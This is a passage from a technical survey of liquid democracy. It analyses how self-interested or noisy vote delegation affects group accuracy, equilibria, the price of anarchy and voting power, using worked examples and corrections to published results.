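If everyone could delegate to everyone, the 0.85 agent would receive all the votes and the group would lose 0.062 in accuracy. A single link between a member of the best community and a member of another is enough to cause the same loss. Everyone in the other community can then delegate to the 0.85 agent, who ends up with two thirds of the votes and decides alone. A link between the other two communities can lower accuracy even further. Their gurus are equally accurate, so one of them may end up with the votes of both communities, and the group's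 accuracy would then be 0.8, below that of its best member.

With separate communities, the gurus don't need to be equally accurate, and small changes in their accuracies have only small effects. The group can also remain more accurate than its best agent when voting is costly. A guru who stops voting can delegate only to a follower, which creates a cycle, so each community keeps a guru. Suppose voting costs everyone 0.05 and the members of each community can all delegate to one another. A community's guru can then be at most 0.05 less accurate than its best member, who would otherwise prefer to vote. Even if all three gurus fall short by the full 0.05, their accuracies are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75, and the majority is right with probability 0.8625, compared with 0.85 for the best agent.

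Community sizes matter because they determine the gurus' weights. Communities with 40, 35 and 25 members work as well as equal ones, since any two outvote the third. If one community has more than half of the members, its guru decides alone. That guru could be one of the 0.8 agents, because larger communities don't necessarily have more accurate gurus.

Separation would also help the group of nine. If it is divided into three communities of three, the 0.75 agent collects only the three votes in its own community, and the agents in the other two are all tied at 0.7. With whole votes, the group's accuracy at equilibrium ranges from 0.805, if each of the other two communities has a single guru, to about 0.847, if all six of their members vote. This is well above the connected group's 0.75 but below the 0.908 from direct voting. Separation limits how many votes a guru can collect, but agents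 within a community can still discard their own judgements.

### Which equilibrium the agents would reach

Even with an exact tie, free voting and a connected network, the group beats $q^*$ only if the agents reach one of the better equilibria, and their preferences don't lead them to one. In the group of seven, every agent gets 0.9 at every equilibrium, whether one guru decides alone or five share the votes. So an agent who cares only about their guru's accuracy has no reason to prefer the equilibrium where the group's accuracy is 0.985 to the one where it is 0.900.

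Counting the equilibria shows how rare the good ones are. If everyone can delegate to everyone and nobody splits a vote, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when it has no cycles and all its gurus are among the five strong agents. By a standard formula for counting such structures, $k$ given gurus allow $k \times 7^{6-k}$ profiles without a cycle, so the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, k \times 7^{6-k} = 143{,}360.$$

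In 139,965 of these equilibria, nearly 98%, one guru has at least four votes and decides alone. Only 20 equilibria reach an accuracy of 0.98496. Three tied agents on their own have 16 equilibria, and the group is more accurate than a single agent only in the one where all three vote.

These counts would be a good guide if agents occasionally reconsidered and picked at random among all the options that are equally good for them. Each revision would give equal chances to all the equilibria it could lead to, so in the long run all the equilibria would be equally likely. The seven agents would then be right with probability about 0.902 on average, barely better than a single strong agent.

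The group would do much better if agents changed their choice only when they gained by it, as in the procedure that Bloembergen and colleagues use, where everyone starts by voting. The five strong agents never switch, because they cannot improve on 0.9. The two weaker agents delegate, and if each delegates directly to one of the five at random, with equal probability, the group's expected accuracy is the 0.981 calculated above. Nobody can become a dictator this way, since even a strong agent chosen by both has only three of the seven votes.

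Which of these predictions is more realistic depends on what people do when they gain nothing by delegating. If a strong agent delegates to an equal out of courtesy or to save time, the group moves towards a dictatorship without anyone's utility changing. The prediction of 0.981 seems reasonable for a group whose members vote by default and have to make some effort to delegate. It seems less reasonable for a group whose members have to choose a delegate when they join.

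For the group to reach 0.985, the two weaker agents must also choose different delegates, although they are in identical positions and the five strong agents look the same to them. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* finds that even when voters want the group to be right, the best equilibria often require some identical voters to delegate and others to vote, and the voters may fail to coordinate. Coordination is harder in the greedy game because the two agents don't care whether they coordinate.

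Showing agents how others have delegated could solve this problem or make it worse. If the weaker agents choose the strong agent with the fewest votes, they spread their votes evenly. If they choose the one with the most votes, they concentrate their votes on a single agent. In a group with five strong and four weak agents, a strong agent chosen by all four weak ones has five of the nine votes and decides alone, although all five strong agents still vote.

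*Resilient Liquid Democracy (2026)* simulates voters using a parameter that sets how strongly they are drawn to popular delegates. Raising it from 0 to 1.5 lowered the accuracy of the outcome by 7% under one ballot-counting rule and by 13% under another, because most delegations went to a few popular people. These voters also look for delegates who resemble them, so the percentages don't carry over to the greedy game. We also don't know how strongly real voters are drawn to popular delegates. According to the same study, existing experiments on liquid democracy have not varied whether participants can see one another's delegations.

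## Accuracy lost at equilibrium

Agents who seek to improve their own accuracy send every vote to the most accurate members, and often to only one of them. A planner who knew everyone's accuracy and could direct each agent's vote would usually distribute the votes differently. The accuracy lost by letting members choose is the difference between the group's accuracy under the planner and its accuracy at equilibrium.

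### Moving votes in fractions

The log-odds rule tells the planner how many votes each agent should hold. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s target is

$$w_i^\star = n \cdot \frac{\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}}{\sum_j \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}}.$$

Zhang and Grossi give an algorithm that reaches these targets if agents can split their votes and anyone can delegate to anyone. An agent whose target is one vote or more keeps their own vote. An agent whose target is below one keeps only that fraction and gives the rest to the agents whose targets exceed one, in proportion to the excess. The targets add up to $n$, so the fractions given away exactly cover the total excess. Nobody who receives a vote passes it on, so no cycles can form.

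In the group of five, the targets are 1.958 votes for each strong agent and 0.361 for each weak one. Each weak agent therefore keeps 0.361 of a vote and gives 0.319 to each strong agent, which brings the group to its highest possible accuracy, 0.92664. If agents can't split their votes, the planner can reach only 0.918, for instance by having one weak agent delegate to a strong one.

Fractional votes do not change accuracy in the group of nine, which stays at 0.908. The targets are 1.26 votes for the best agent and 0.97 for each of the others, but one vote each is already the best rule. In the group of seven, each strong agent should hold 1.30 votes and each weak one 0.24. Any three strong agents then outvote the other four, and accuracy is 0.991.

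These figures assume that agents cast fractions of votes. If a share is instead the chance of delegating a whole vote, the algorithm's solution for the group of five has an expected accuracy of only 0.907, below the 0.918 available with whole votes. The algorithm also fails if agents keep passing on the same share of whatever they hold. The weak agents' votes then move to the strong agents until each strong agent has 2.5, and the accuracy is 0.9. This contradicts Zhang and Grossi's claim, in their 2021 version, that the algorithm also suits repeated transfers.

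### Passing votes through a network

On a network, an agent with votes to give away may not know anyone who needs them. Zhang and Grossi's second algorithm sends the votes through other agents, which is possible if a path of acquaintances connects every pair of agents. Their example has four agents, here called A, B, C and D, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. A knows only B, while B, C and D all know one another.

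The targets are 0 votes for A, 1.831 for B, 0.338 for C and 1.831 for D. To meet them, A should give half a vote each to B and D, and C should give 0.331 to each of them. The planner can choose any path for each transfer. Zhang and Grossi send A's half vote for D through B and C, and they send C's transfer to B by the longer route, through D. Adding up the transfers on each link gives the first column of figures below.

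| Link | Total transfers | After removing the circle |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B → C | 0.500 | 0.169 |
| C → D | 1.162 | 0.831 |
| D → B | 0.331 | 0 |

Votes now flow in a circle from B to C to D and back to B. The planner breaks the circle by subtracting its smallest flow, 0.331, from all three links. Each agent in the circle then receives 0.331 less and passes on 0.331 less, so everyone keeps the same number of votes.

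The last step converts the flows into the fraction of votes each agent passes on. B holds two votes after receiving A's and passes about 8% of them to C. C then holds 1.169 votes and passes 71% of them to D. All four agents end up with their target number of votes. Any two of B, C and D can outvote the third, so the group is right with probability 0.918.

When the circle disappears, the published example mistakenly subtracts 0.169 instead of 0.331, which leaves B with 2.162 of the four votes. B would then decide alone, with accuracy 0.9. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm.

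Self-interested agents would not follow either plan. In the group of five, a weak agent who keeps 0.361 of its vote gets an average accuracy of 0.79 from the whole vote, but would get 0.9 by giving all of it to a strong agent.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a standard measure of what a group loses through selfish choices. Zhang and Grossi define it for group accuracy as

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{highest group accuracy of any profile}}{\text{lowest group accuracy of any equilibrium}}.$$

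A price of 1 means that selfish delegation costs the group nothing. In the greedy delegation game on a connected network, the denominator is always $q^*$, because at the worst equilibrium one of the most accurate agents decides alone. For the three example groups, the definition gives:

| Group | Best achievable | Worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Errors: best achievable | Errors: worst equilibrium |
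|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 0.927 | 0.900 | 1.03 | 7.3% | 10% |
| Nine agents | 0.908 | 0.750 | 1.21 | 9.2% | 25% |
| Seven agents | 0.991 | 0.900 | 1.10 | 0.9% | 10% |

The price of anarchy, a ratio of accuracies, is highest for the group of nine, but errors increase by a larger factor in the group of seven. At its worst equilibrium, the group of seven makes nearly twelve times as many errors as necessary, while the group of nine makes fewer than three times as many. The ratio of accuracies barely changes when a small error rate grows tenfold, so it makes losses in very accurate groups look small.

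The cause of the loss also differs between groups. In the group of seven, the best equilibrium with split votes is as accurate as the best arrangement a planner could choose, so the agents lose accuracy only if they settle on a worse equilibrium. In the groups of five and nine, every equilibrium falls short of the planner's best arrangement by the full amount of the loss.

### The limit in large groups

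Zhang and Grossi prove that the price of anarchy approaches $1/q^*$ as the group grows. Since accuracy at the worst equilibrium stays at $q^*$, we only need to show that the best achievable accuracy approaches 1.

Suppose that every agent has an accuracy of at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. If all $n$ agents vote directly, the expected number of correct votes is at least $n/2+\delta n$. The group can go wrong only if the actual number falls at least $\delta n$ below its expected value. The votes are independent, so the variance of their number is at most $n/4$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

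$$P(\text{no correct majority}) \;\le\; \frac{n/4}{(\delta n)^2} = \frac{1}{4\delta^2 n}.$$

This approaches zero as $n$ grows. The planner can always do at least as well as direct voting, so the best achievable accuracy approaches 1 and the price approaches $1/q^*$.

The published proof assumes only that each accuracy is above 0.5, which is not enough. Suppose that agents with accuracies 0.731, 0.622, 0.562, 0.531 and so on join one with accuracy 0.9. The newcomers' log-odds are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, halving each time, so their sum never reaches 2. The agent with accuracy 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so it should decide alone however many others join. The best achievable accuracy stays at 0.9 and the price of anarchy stays at 1.

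When accuracies stay above one half by a fixed margin, the price can approach its limit quickly. If the group of nine grows to 25 by adding agents with accuracy 0.7, direct voting is right with probability 0.98 and the price is 1.31, compared with a limit of 1.33. The price cannot exceed $1/q^*$ for any group size, because the probability that a group is right is at most 1. The price is therefore always below 2, and selfish delegation can reduce accuracy most when even the best agent is not very accurate.

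### Why splitting votes can raise the price

Letting agents split their votes can raise the price of anarchy, even though it also allows better equilibria. In the group of five, it raises the best achievable accuracy from 0.918 to 0.927, so the price of anarchy rises from 1.02 to 1.03. The worst equilibrium still has an accuracy of 0.9, because agents can still give all their votes to one guru.

In the group of seven, splitting raises the accuracy of the best equilibrium from 0.985 to 0.991. This doesn't change the price, which depends only on the worst equilibrium. Splitting doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy in this group either, because a planner can reach 0.991 with whole votes by telling the two weak agents to delegate to each other. Their votes then disappear in a loop, and the five strong agents decide with one vote each. The weak agents would never choose this, since an agent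 in a loop gets a utility of 0.

If each share of a split vote is the probability of delegating the whole vote, and group accuracy is the average over the resulting whole-vote profiles, then splitting votes doesn't change the accuracy lost at equilibrium. The average accuracy of these profiles can't be higher than the accuracy of the best one.

### Measuring the loss by average accuracy

Bloembergen and colleagues define a price of anarchy using average accuracy instead of group accuracy. It lies between 1 and 2 because an agent's accuracy at equilibrium is always between 0.5 and 1. It equals 1 if nobody knows anybody else, since everyone must then vote.

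The price is close to 2 in the earlier example, where 99 perfect experts find voting too much effort and delegate to an agent with accuracy 0.52. Average accuracy would be 0.995 if everybody voted, but it is 0.52 at equilibrium, so the price is 1.91.

Their gain is the change in average accuracy from direct voting to the worst equilibrium, and it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the group with 99 experts, it is about −0.48. The gain can also be near the upper limit. If one agent is always right, the other 99 have accuracy 0.51 and can delegate only to that agent, and voting takes no effort, average accuracy rises from 0.515 to 1, a gain of 0.485.

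The gain can be negative only when voting takes effort. At equilibrium, each agent's utility is at least their own accuracy minus their effort of voting, since they could always vote themselves. Average accuracy can therefore fall below that of direct voting by at most the average effort.

In a greedy delegation game on a connected network, this version of the price is always 1, because every agent gets $q^*$ at equilibrium and no average can be higher. By this measure the group of nine loses nothing, although its price for group accuracy is 1.21. Average accuracy can reflect the loss when people avoid the effort of voting, but not the loss when they give up independent judgements.

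### Planning with whole votes

Both of Zhang and Grossi's algorithms are fast for large groups. The planner's problem becomes much harder if agents must delegate whole votes on a network with one-way links. Caragiannis and Micha (2019) proved in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* that even estimating the best achievable accuracy to within 1/16 is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

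The proof uses a network in which one agent is always right but nobody can delegate to them. All the others have an accuracy of 0.5, and their votes can all end up with two gurus. If these two hold equally many votes, the agent who is always right settles every disagreement between them. The group is then wrong only when both gurus are wrong, so its accuracy is 3/4. Any other arrangement gives at most 11/16. But votes move through the network in large bundles, and the links allow an equal division only if a certain logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is a well-known hard problem.

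The proof does not cover the connected networks with two-way links that Zhang and Grossi study. It does explain why fractions help, since a planner who can split bundles can more easily make two piles equal.

Caragiannis and Micha also show that a good plan may send votes to less accurate agents. In one of their examples, five agents have accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The fourth can delegate to the second or third, and the fifth only to the third. Nobody else can delegate. The possible outcomes include:

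| Delegations | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| Fourth and fifth agents to the third | 0.700 |
| Fourth agent to the second, fifth to the third | 0.850 |

Under the best plan, the fourth agent, whose accuracy is 0.6, delegates to the second, whose accuracy is only 0.5. This helps the group because the second and third agents then have two votes each, and the first agent, who is always right, decides whenever they disagree. If the two delegating agents wanted the most accurate guru, they would both choose the third agent instead. The group would then be right with probability 0.7, which is lower than under direct voting, and the price of anarchy would be 1.21.

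Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters who act independently should be expected to find the truth if it is so hard to find with coordination. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) argues in response that liquid democracy needs only to do better than the representative systems it would replace, not to find the best possible delegations. This argument is fair, because hardness in the worst case doesn't show that ordinary cases are hard or that near-best delegations are hard to find.

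*When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) shows that if some voters are worse than chance, no fast method can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best achievable accuracy, unless P = NP. If no voter is worse than chance, direct voting achieves at least half of the best accuracy, but only because it is right at least half of the time.

In simulations, however, simple methods worked well. One method, which repeatedly adds or removes whichever guru improves accuracy most, came close to the true optimum on random networks of up to 13 voters, where the team could compute it. The planner in these tests knew only which 0.1-wide bracket each voter's accuracy fell in. The simple methods also did far better than direct voting in larger groups, but direct voting was easy to beat because the voters' average accuracy was slightly below 0.5.

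Other planners have more modest aims or fewer powers. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) considers a planner who only tries to keep the heaviest guru's weight low, which doesn't require knowing anyone's accuracy. Doing this well in every case is also NP-hard, but it helps a great deal if each delegator names two acceptable delegates and the planner chooses between them. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (2025) describes work by Birmpas and colleagues on a planner with a fixed budget for rewarding voters who become representatives. The planner spends it to make the right decision as likely as possible.

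### Giving up some stability

A planner could also look for a profile that agents have only a little reason to leave. *Pirates in Wonderland* studies this compromise for total utility, in games where voters can assign each possible guru any value from 0 to 1.

Exact equilibria in these games give no guarantee on total utility. In the earlier example, three voters' likes run in a circle. If each gets only 0.01 from voting instead of ½, while the guru they like is still worth 1, then in the only equilibrium each votes with probability 0.01 and otherwise delegates to the guru they like. They mostly end up in a cycle, and their utilities add up to 0.03. The total would be 1.02 if two of them voted and the third delegated to the one they like.

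The paper's guarantee therefore depends on relaxing stability. In an ε-equilibrium, each voter gets at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of what their best alternative would give them, and some ε-equilibrium achieves at least a fraction ε of the highest possible total. With ε = ½, for example, everyone in that equilibrium gets at least half of what they could get by switching, and the total is at least half of the maximum.

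The proof takes the gurus from a profile with the highest total utility and requires each of them to vote with probability at least ε. Everyone otherwise chooses what is best for them, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a profile exists in which they all do so. The gurus lose at most a fraction ε of their utility, because their choice is constrained only with probability ε. Each of the other voters could delegate directly to their guru from the original profile, who votes with probability at least ε, so they get at least a fraction ε of their original utility.

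No better guarantee is possible. Suppose that 100 voters each get 1 if a certain expert is their guru and 0 otherwise, while the expert gets nothing from voting and a tiny benefit from delegating. In an ε-equilibrium, the expert votes with probability at most ε, so each of the 100 voters gets at most ε in expectation.

The proof relies on knowing the gurus in the profile with the highest total, and finding that profile is NP-hard. The paper also gives a fast method, in which everyone votes with probability ½ and otherwise delegates to their favourite. This guarantees only a quarter of the highest total, and voters may get as little as a quarter of what they could get by switching.

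In the greedy delegation game on a connected network, every equilibrium maximizes summed utility because each agent gets the maximum, $q^*$. The theorem doesn't cover group accuracy, which can conflict with stability, but in the example groups a little tolerance is enough to resolve the conflict. In the group of five, each weak agent needs to keep only a hundredth of a vote and can divide the rest equally between the strong agents. The weak agents then still decide whenever the strong ones disagree, so the group reaches the planner's accuracy of 0.92664. Each weak agent's own accuracy falls only from 0.9 to 0.897.

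The group of nine needs more tolerance, because eight agents would each have to give up 0.05 in accuracy for direct voting to last.

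## Delegators who choose imperfectly or want power

Agents might accept a less accurate guru because they misjudge one another's accuracy or because they want a say in the decision. Either way, the most accurate agents may no longer receive every vote.

### Choosing with errors

Quantal response equilibrium is a standard game-theoretic model of players who sometimes make mistakes, but are less likely to make those that lower their payoff more. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define it as an equilibrium in which every player errs in this way and correctly anticipates the others' errors. They prove that such equilibria exist and that, in the most common version, the logit model, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish.

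Zhang and Grossi apply the logit model to delegation. Agent $i$ chooses option $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_{ik}}},$$

where $U_{ij}$ is the agent's utility from delegating the whole vote to $j$, or from voting if $j$ is the agent. The sum covers the agent and all the agent's neighbours. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how precisely agents choose. At $\lambda = 0$, they choose at random. At $\lambda = 4$, an agent is 3.3 times as likely to choose a voter with accuracy 0.9 as one with accuracy 0.6, and at $\lambda = 20$ about 400 times as likely.

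### Thirty agents with noisy choices

Zhang and Grossi simulated this rule with 30 agents, whose accuracies averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.075. In their random networks, any two agents knew each other with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. All agents began by voting, then took turns applying the rule until no agent's probabilities changed. They tried ten values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 80 and ran each combination of settings 50 times.

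When $\lambda$ was 2, 4 or 6, group accuracy was statistically significantly higher than under direct voting at all four network densities. When $\lambda$ was above 8, group accuracy fell sharply. As $\lambda$ increased over its whole range, the average accuracy of the gurus, weighted by their votes, rose from 0.7 to about 0.83, roughly the accuracy of the best agents. The Gini coefficient of the weights rose from near 0 (almost equal weights) to near 1 (one agent has nearly all the weight).

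The improvement over direct voting must have been small. A group of thirty agents, each with accuracy 0.7, is right with probability 0.988 if they vote directly, so delegation could add at most 0.012. The loss at high $\lambda$, where one guru dominates, can be much larger.

### Why some noise can help

A simplified version of the model shows why moderate noise can improve accuracy. Suppose everyone knows everyone, and each agent applies the rule once, starting from a profile in which all vote, then splits its vote according to the resulting probabilities. Each agent's weight is then proportional to $e^{\lambda q}$.

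For accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the log-odds rule gives weights in the ratio 1 : 2.1 : 3.4. With $\lambda = 6$, the noisy agents produce a similar ratio of 1 : 1.8 : 3.3. With $\lambda = 40$, they produce 1 : 55 : 2,981, so the most accurate agent outweighs dozens of others. The agents come close to the log-odds rule at $\lambda = 6$ without trying to follow it, because they favour better delegates by a moderate factor and the best weights also differ by a moderate factor.

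The same calculation gives these accuracies for the three example groups:

| $\lambda$ | Five agents (two at 0.9, three at 0.6) | Nine agents (one at 0.75, eight at 0.7) | Seven agents (five at 0.9, two at 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.991 |
| 40 | 0.927 | 0.764 | 0.991 |
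| 60 | 0.927 | 0.750 | 0.991 |

For any $\lambda$ between about 2.3 and 13.9, all three groups reach the highest accuracy possible with any weights. In the group of nine, accuracy starts to fall when the best agent has more than twice the weight of each of the others, and the best agent becomes a dictator when $\lambda$ passes about 41.6.

Precise choices do no harm in the other two groups because several agents tie for the highest accuracy. The rule gives tied agents equal shares, so the seven agents don't have to coordinate on whom to support. In the group of five, the weak agents keep a tiny share of the votes at any finite $\lambda$, which is enough to settle disagreements between the two strong agents.

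Other ways of making weights more equal can have the same effect. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) gives an example in which votes lose weight at each step of a delegation chain. This stops a guru with accuracy 0.9 from outvoting two gurus with accuracy 0.8 each, and group accuracy rises from 0.9 to about 0.928.

### If agents really delegate at random

The results for $\lambda$ of 2, 4 and 6 come from the model in which each share is a probability of delegating the whole vote. Zhang and Grossi again calculate group accuracy from averaged weights, which can greatly overstate how often the group is right.

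If 30 agents all know one another and all have accuracy 0.7, the model's definitions imply that with $\lambda = 4$ each votes in person only about 12% of the time, mainly because voting is one option alongside 29 possible delegates. On average, three or four agents would then decide for everyone, and many votes would be lost in cycles. The group's accuracy would be at most about 0.77, even if a coin decided whenever nobody voted. However, the averaged weights are equal for all 30 agents and give an accuracy of 0.988.

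The simulations in which agents transfer actual shares of their votes don't have this problem. In these, accuracy fell sharply only above $\lambda = 20$, and noisy delegation significantly outperformed direct voting at one of the ten values tested, $\lambda = 10$. Agents probably have to choose more precisely in this model because a transferred share keeps moving through the network until it is spread over the whole group, almost regardless of who receives it first. An agent's possible delegates therefore differ little in utility. The evidence that noisy delegation can beat direct voting is fairly narrow, and it applies to systems that count fractions of votes.

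### Where the noise would come from

Nothing in the model leads agents to the helpful range of $\lambda$. Zhang and Grossi set $\lambda$ themselves, giving every agent the same value, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the size of players' errors from experiments. An agent who learned to judge others more precisely would usually find a more accurate guru, so experience would tend to raise $\lambda$ and could eventually make the group less accurate. Zhang and Grossi list a mathematical analysis of group accuracy under quantal response as future work.

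Real mistakes may also differ from those in the logit model, which spread votes across all of an agent's acquaintances. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could vote or delegate to a publicly identified expert. They delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the equilibrium that beats direct voting, so their mistakes concentrated votes on the experts. However, this was not a greedy delegation game, because participants earned money when the group was right.

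### Choosing once, with only local knowledge

Votes can also stay dispersed when agents choose precisely but know little. This happened in simulations by Bloembergen and colleagues, in which 250 agents knew only their neighbours' accuracies and all chose once, at the same time.

When voting takes no effort, an agent delegates to the most accurate neighbour if that neighbour is more accurate than the agent. Accuracy rises at every step of a delegation chain, so there can be no cycles. The gurus are the agents who are more accurate than all their neighbours. If everyone has $d$ neighbours, an agent is the most accurate of the $d+1$ agents in their neighbourhood with probability $1/(d+1)$. A group of 250 agents therefore has 50 gurus on average when $d$ is 4, and 10 when $d$ is 24.

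In the simulations, average accuracy was always higher than under direct voting and rose with density, but a correct majority became less likely. Having few gurus doesn't explain a large loss on its own, since a majority of nine equally weighted gurus, each with accuracy 0.85, would be right 99.4% of the time. Unequal weights must account for much of any larger loss.

Scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many neighbours, had the lowest probability of a correct majority at every density, although they had more gurus. These gurus were less accurate on average, since an agent with only two or three neighbours can easily be more accurate than all of them, while a well-connected guru collects votes from a large part of the network. Bloembergen and colleagues suggest that agents in small-world networks do better because short distances put them close to their best guru. However, in their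 own measurements of networks with four neighbours per agent, small-world networks had the longest average distances.

Local knowledge can make a group more accurate by keeping its best member from collecting too many votes. If the group of nine stands in a row with the 0.75 agent at one end, only that agent's neighbour delegates in a one-shot game. The best agent then has two votes and the other seven agents keep theirs, so the group is right with probability 0.890, compared with 0.750 if the agents could keep revising their choices.

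### How a small effort creates cycles

This protection fails when voting takes effort. Suppose A has accuracy 0.85, B has 0.84, each is the other's most accurate neighbour, and the effort of voting lowers each one's payoff by 0.025. A expects 0.825 from voting and 0.84 from delegating to B, while B expects 0.85 from delegating to A. So each delegates to the other, and everyone who relies on either of them loses their vote.

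In these simulations, if no two agents are equally accurate, every cycle has exactly two members. When X delegates to Y and Y also delegates, Y chooses someone at least as accurate as X, because X is one of Y's neighbours. Accuracy therefore never falls over two steps of a chain, so a chain can return to an earlier agent only by going back and forth between two agents.

When two agents delegate to each other, one of them is always more accurate than all of their own neighbours, and would have been a guru if voting took no effort. In a network where everyone has 24 neighbours, there can be only about ten such pairs on average. With an average effort of 0.025, up to half of the 250 agents ended up with no guru in dense networks. If that happens when everyone has 24 neighbours, more than a hundred of the agents without a guru are followers of a cycle rather than members of one.

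Density makes the problem worse because the best agent in a larger neighbourhood usually has a smaller lead. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five agents leads the second best by 0.033 on average, but the best of 25 leads by only 0.022. That is less than the average effort, so the best agent is often tempted to delegate.

In games with effort, both average accuracy and the probability of a correct majority fell as networks became denser. If half of the agents have no guru and are assigned an accuracy of 0.5, and the other half have gurus with accuracy 0.85, average accuracy is 0.675, compared with 0.75 under direct voting.

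### Measuring a delegator's power

In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi study agents who care about their influence as well as their accuracy. They measure influence with an extension of the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. If a coin toss decides whether each of the other agents joins a coalition, an agent's standard index is the probability that the coalition has too few votes to win but would win if the agent joined.

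In the extended version, a delegated vote counts only if the delegator, the guru and everyone between them on the chain belong to the coalition. This gives delegators some power, because gurus depend on votes that delegators could withhold.

Suppose four agents need three votes to win and agent 4 is the only guru. If the votes run along a chain from agent 1 through 2 and 3 to agent 4, agent 1's power is 0, because its vote counts only when the other three are in the coalition, and they already have enough votes to win. Agent 4's power is 1/4. If the other three delegate directly to agent 4 instead, agent 1's power is 1/4 and agent 4's is 1/2, although agent 4 holds four votes either way. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) develops related indices for networks that restrict who can delegate to whom.

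An agent's utility in this game is their guru's accuracy multiplied by their own power. Delegating can give the agent a more accurate guru, but it never increases the agent's power.

### Two equilibria for the group of nine

If everyone votes in a group with an odd number of members and a simple majority decides, delegating cuts an agent's power in half. The agent is decisive only when exactly half of the others are in the coalition. After the agent delegates, the guru must also be in that half, which happens half the time. A guru would have to be at least twice as accurate as the agent to make up for this, which is impossible because every agent's accuracy is above 0.5. It follows from the definitions that direct voting is an equilibrium in every such group, whatever the network.

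In the group of nine, an agent with accuracy 0.7 has a power of 0.273 and a utility of 0.191 under direct voting. Delegating to the best agent would reduce its power to 0.137 and its utility to 0.103. The group therefore has an equilibrium with an accuracy of 0.908 that would not exist if its members cared only about their guru's accuracy.

It is also an equilibrium for all eight to delegate to the best agent, with a group accuracy of 0.750. A delegator who takes back their vote still has a power of only 0.137, because no coalition can reach five votes without the best agent, and their accuracy factor falls from 0.75 to 0.7. All eight delegators would be better off under direct voting, but none gains by being the only one to take back their vote. Wanting power can therefore keep a group from concentrating its votes, but it does not break up an existing concentration.

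### When an equilibrium exists

Zhang and Grossi prove that an equilibrium always exists if any agent can delegate to any other. In their proof, all agents except the most accurate one take turns deciding whether to delegate to that agent, and a delegation cannot be undone. As more agents delegate, those who have already delegated keep the same power, and those still voting, apart from the most accurate agent, never gain any. So nobody who has delegated comes to regret it, and the process ends at an equilibrium.

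They also claim that there may be no equilibrium on other networks, but their example does not show this. It has six agents with accuracies 0.51, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, who need four votes to win. The first and second can delegate only to the third, and the fourth and fifth only to the sixth. This game has an equilibrium in which the first agent delegates and everyone else votes.

According to the published proof, the fourth agent would leave this profile and delegate, with a power of 3/16. The correct power is 5/32, which appears later in the same proof, and delegating would reduce the agent's utility from 0.150 to 0.141. No other agent gains by switching either. The claim may still be true for some other game, but this example does not prove it.

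### More greed for power, more equal power

Zhang and Grossi also simulated 30 agents, with 16 votes needed to win. They varied the agents' greed for power by raising the power factor in the utility to an exponent between 0, where only accuracy matters, and 1, where power counts fully. All agents began by voting directly. In one version each agent chose once, and in another the agents took turns considering randomly picked neighbours.

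Greedier agents delegated less, and power became more equal. When agents took turns, the average length of delegation chains fell from about 5.5 with an exponent of 0 to 1.2 at 0.25 and 0.5 at 1. In separate runs with an exponent of 1, on average fewer than 6% of agents delegated.

The definition of power explains why so few agents delegated. In a group of 30 where everyone votes, the first agent to delegate keeps only 15/29 of their power. With an exponent of 1, delegating benefits the agent only if the guru is at least 1.93 times as accurate. With an exponent of 0.25, the guru needs to be only 18% more accurate.

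With that exponent, however, only about 17 of the 50 runs settled within 50 rounds. The other games may still have had equilibria. The program estimated power from 15,000 random coalitions at a time, and errors in these estimates may have made agents with nearly equal options switch back and forth.

In these simulations, Zhang and Grossi report the average accuracy of the gurus, weighted by their votes, but did not measure group accuracy. The average was higher when more agents delegated. They leave open whether a desire for power leads to better decisions. Their settings would have made a difference in group accuracy hard to detect. With a mean accuracy of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the best of 30 agents is often close to perfect, so even a group with that agent as dictator would rarely be wrong.

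In the three example groups, whether wanting power improves accuracy depends on who is in the group. If agents want power strongly enough to keep voting directly, the groups of nine and seven are more accurate than they would be under a single guru, but the group of five is slightly less accurate.

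## Agents who want the group to be right

In the greedy delegation game, agents care only about the accuracy of their own guru. Suppose instead that every agent receives 1 if the group decides correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Each agent's expected payoff is then the group's accuracy, so this is a common-interest game. It probably describes a jury or a company board better than the greedy game does.

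### Why the best profile is now stable

The delegation profile with the highest group accuracy is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's payoff is the group's accuracy. An agent could gain by changing their own choice only if the change raised the group's accuracy, and no profile has a higher accuracy. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied this property of common-interest games to Condorcet's theorem. The theorem assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is right, although even people with the same aim may have strategic reasons not to. McLennan showed that if honest voting makes a group accurate, some equilibrium is at least as accurate. The argument doesn't require independent errors or a particular network.

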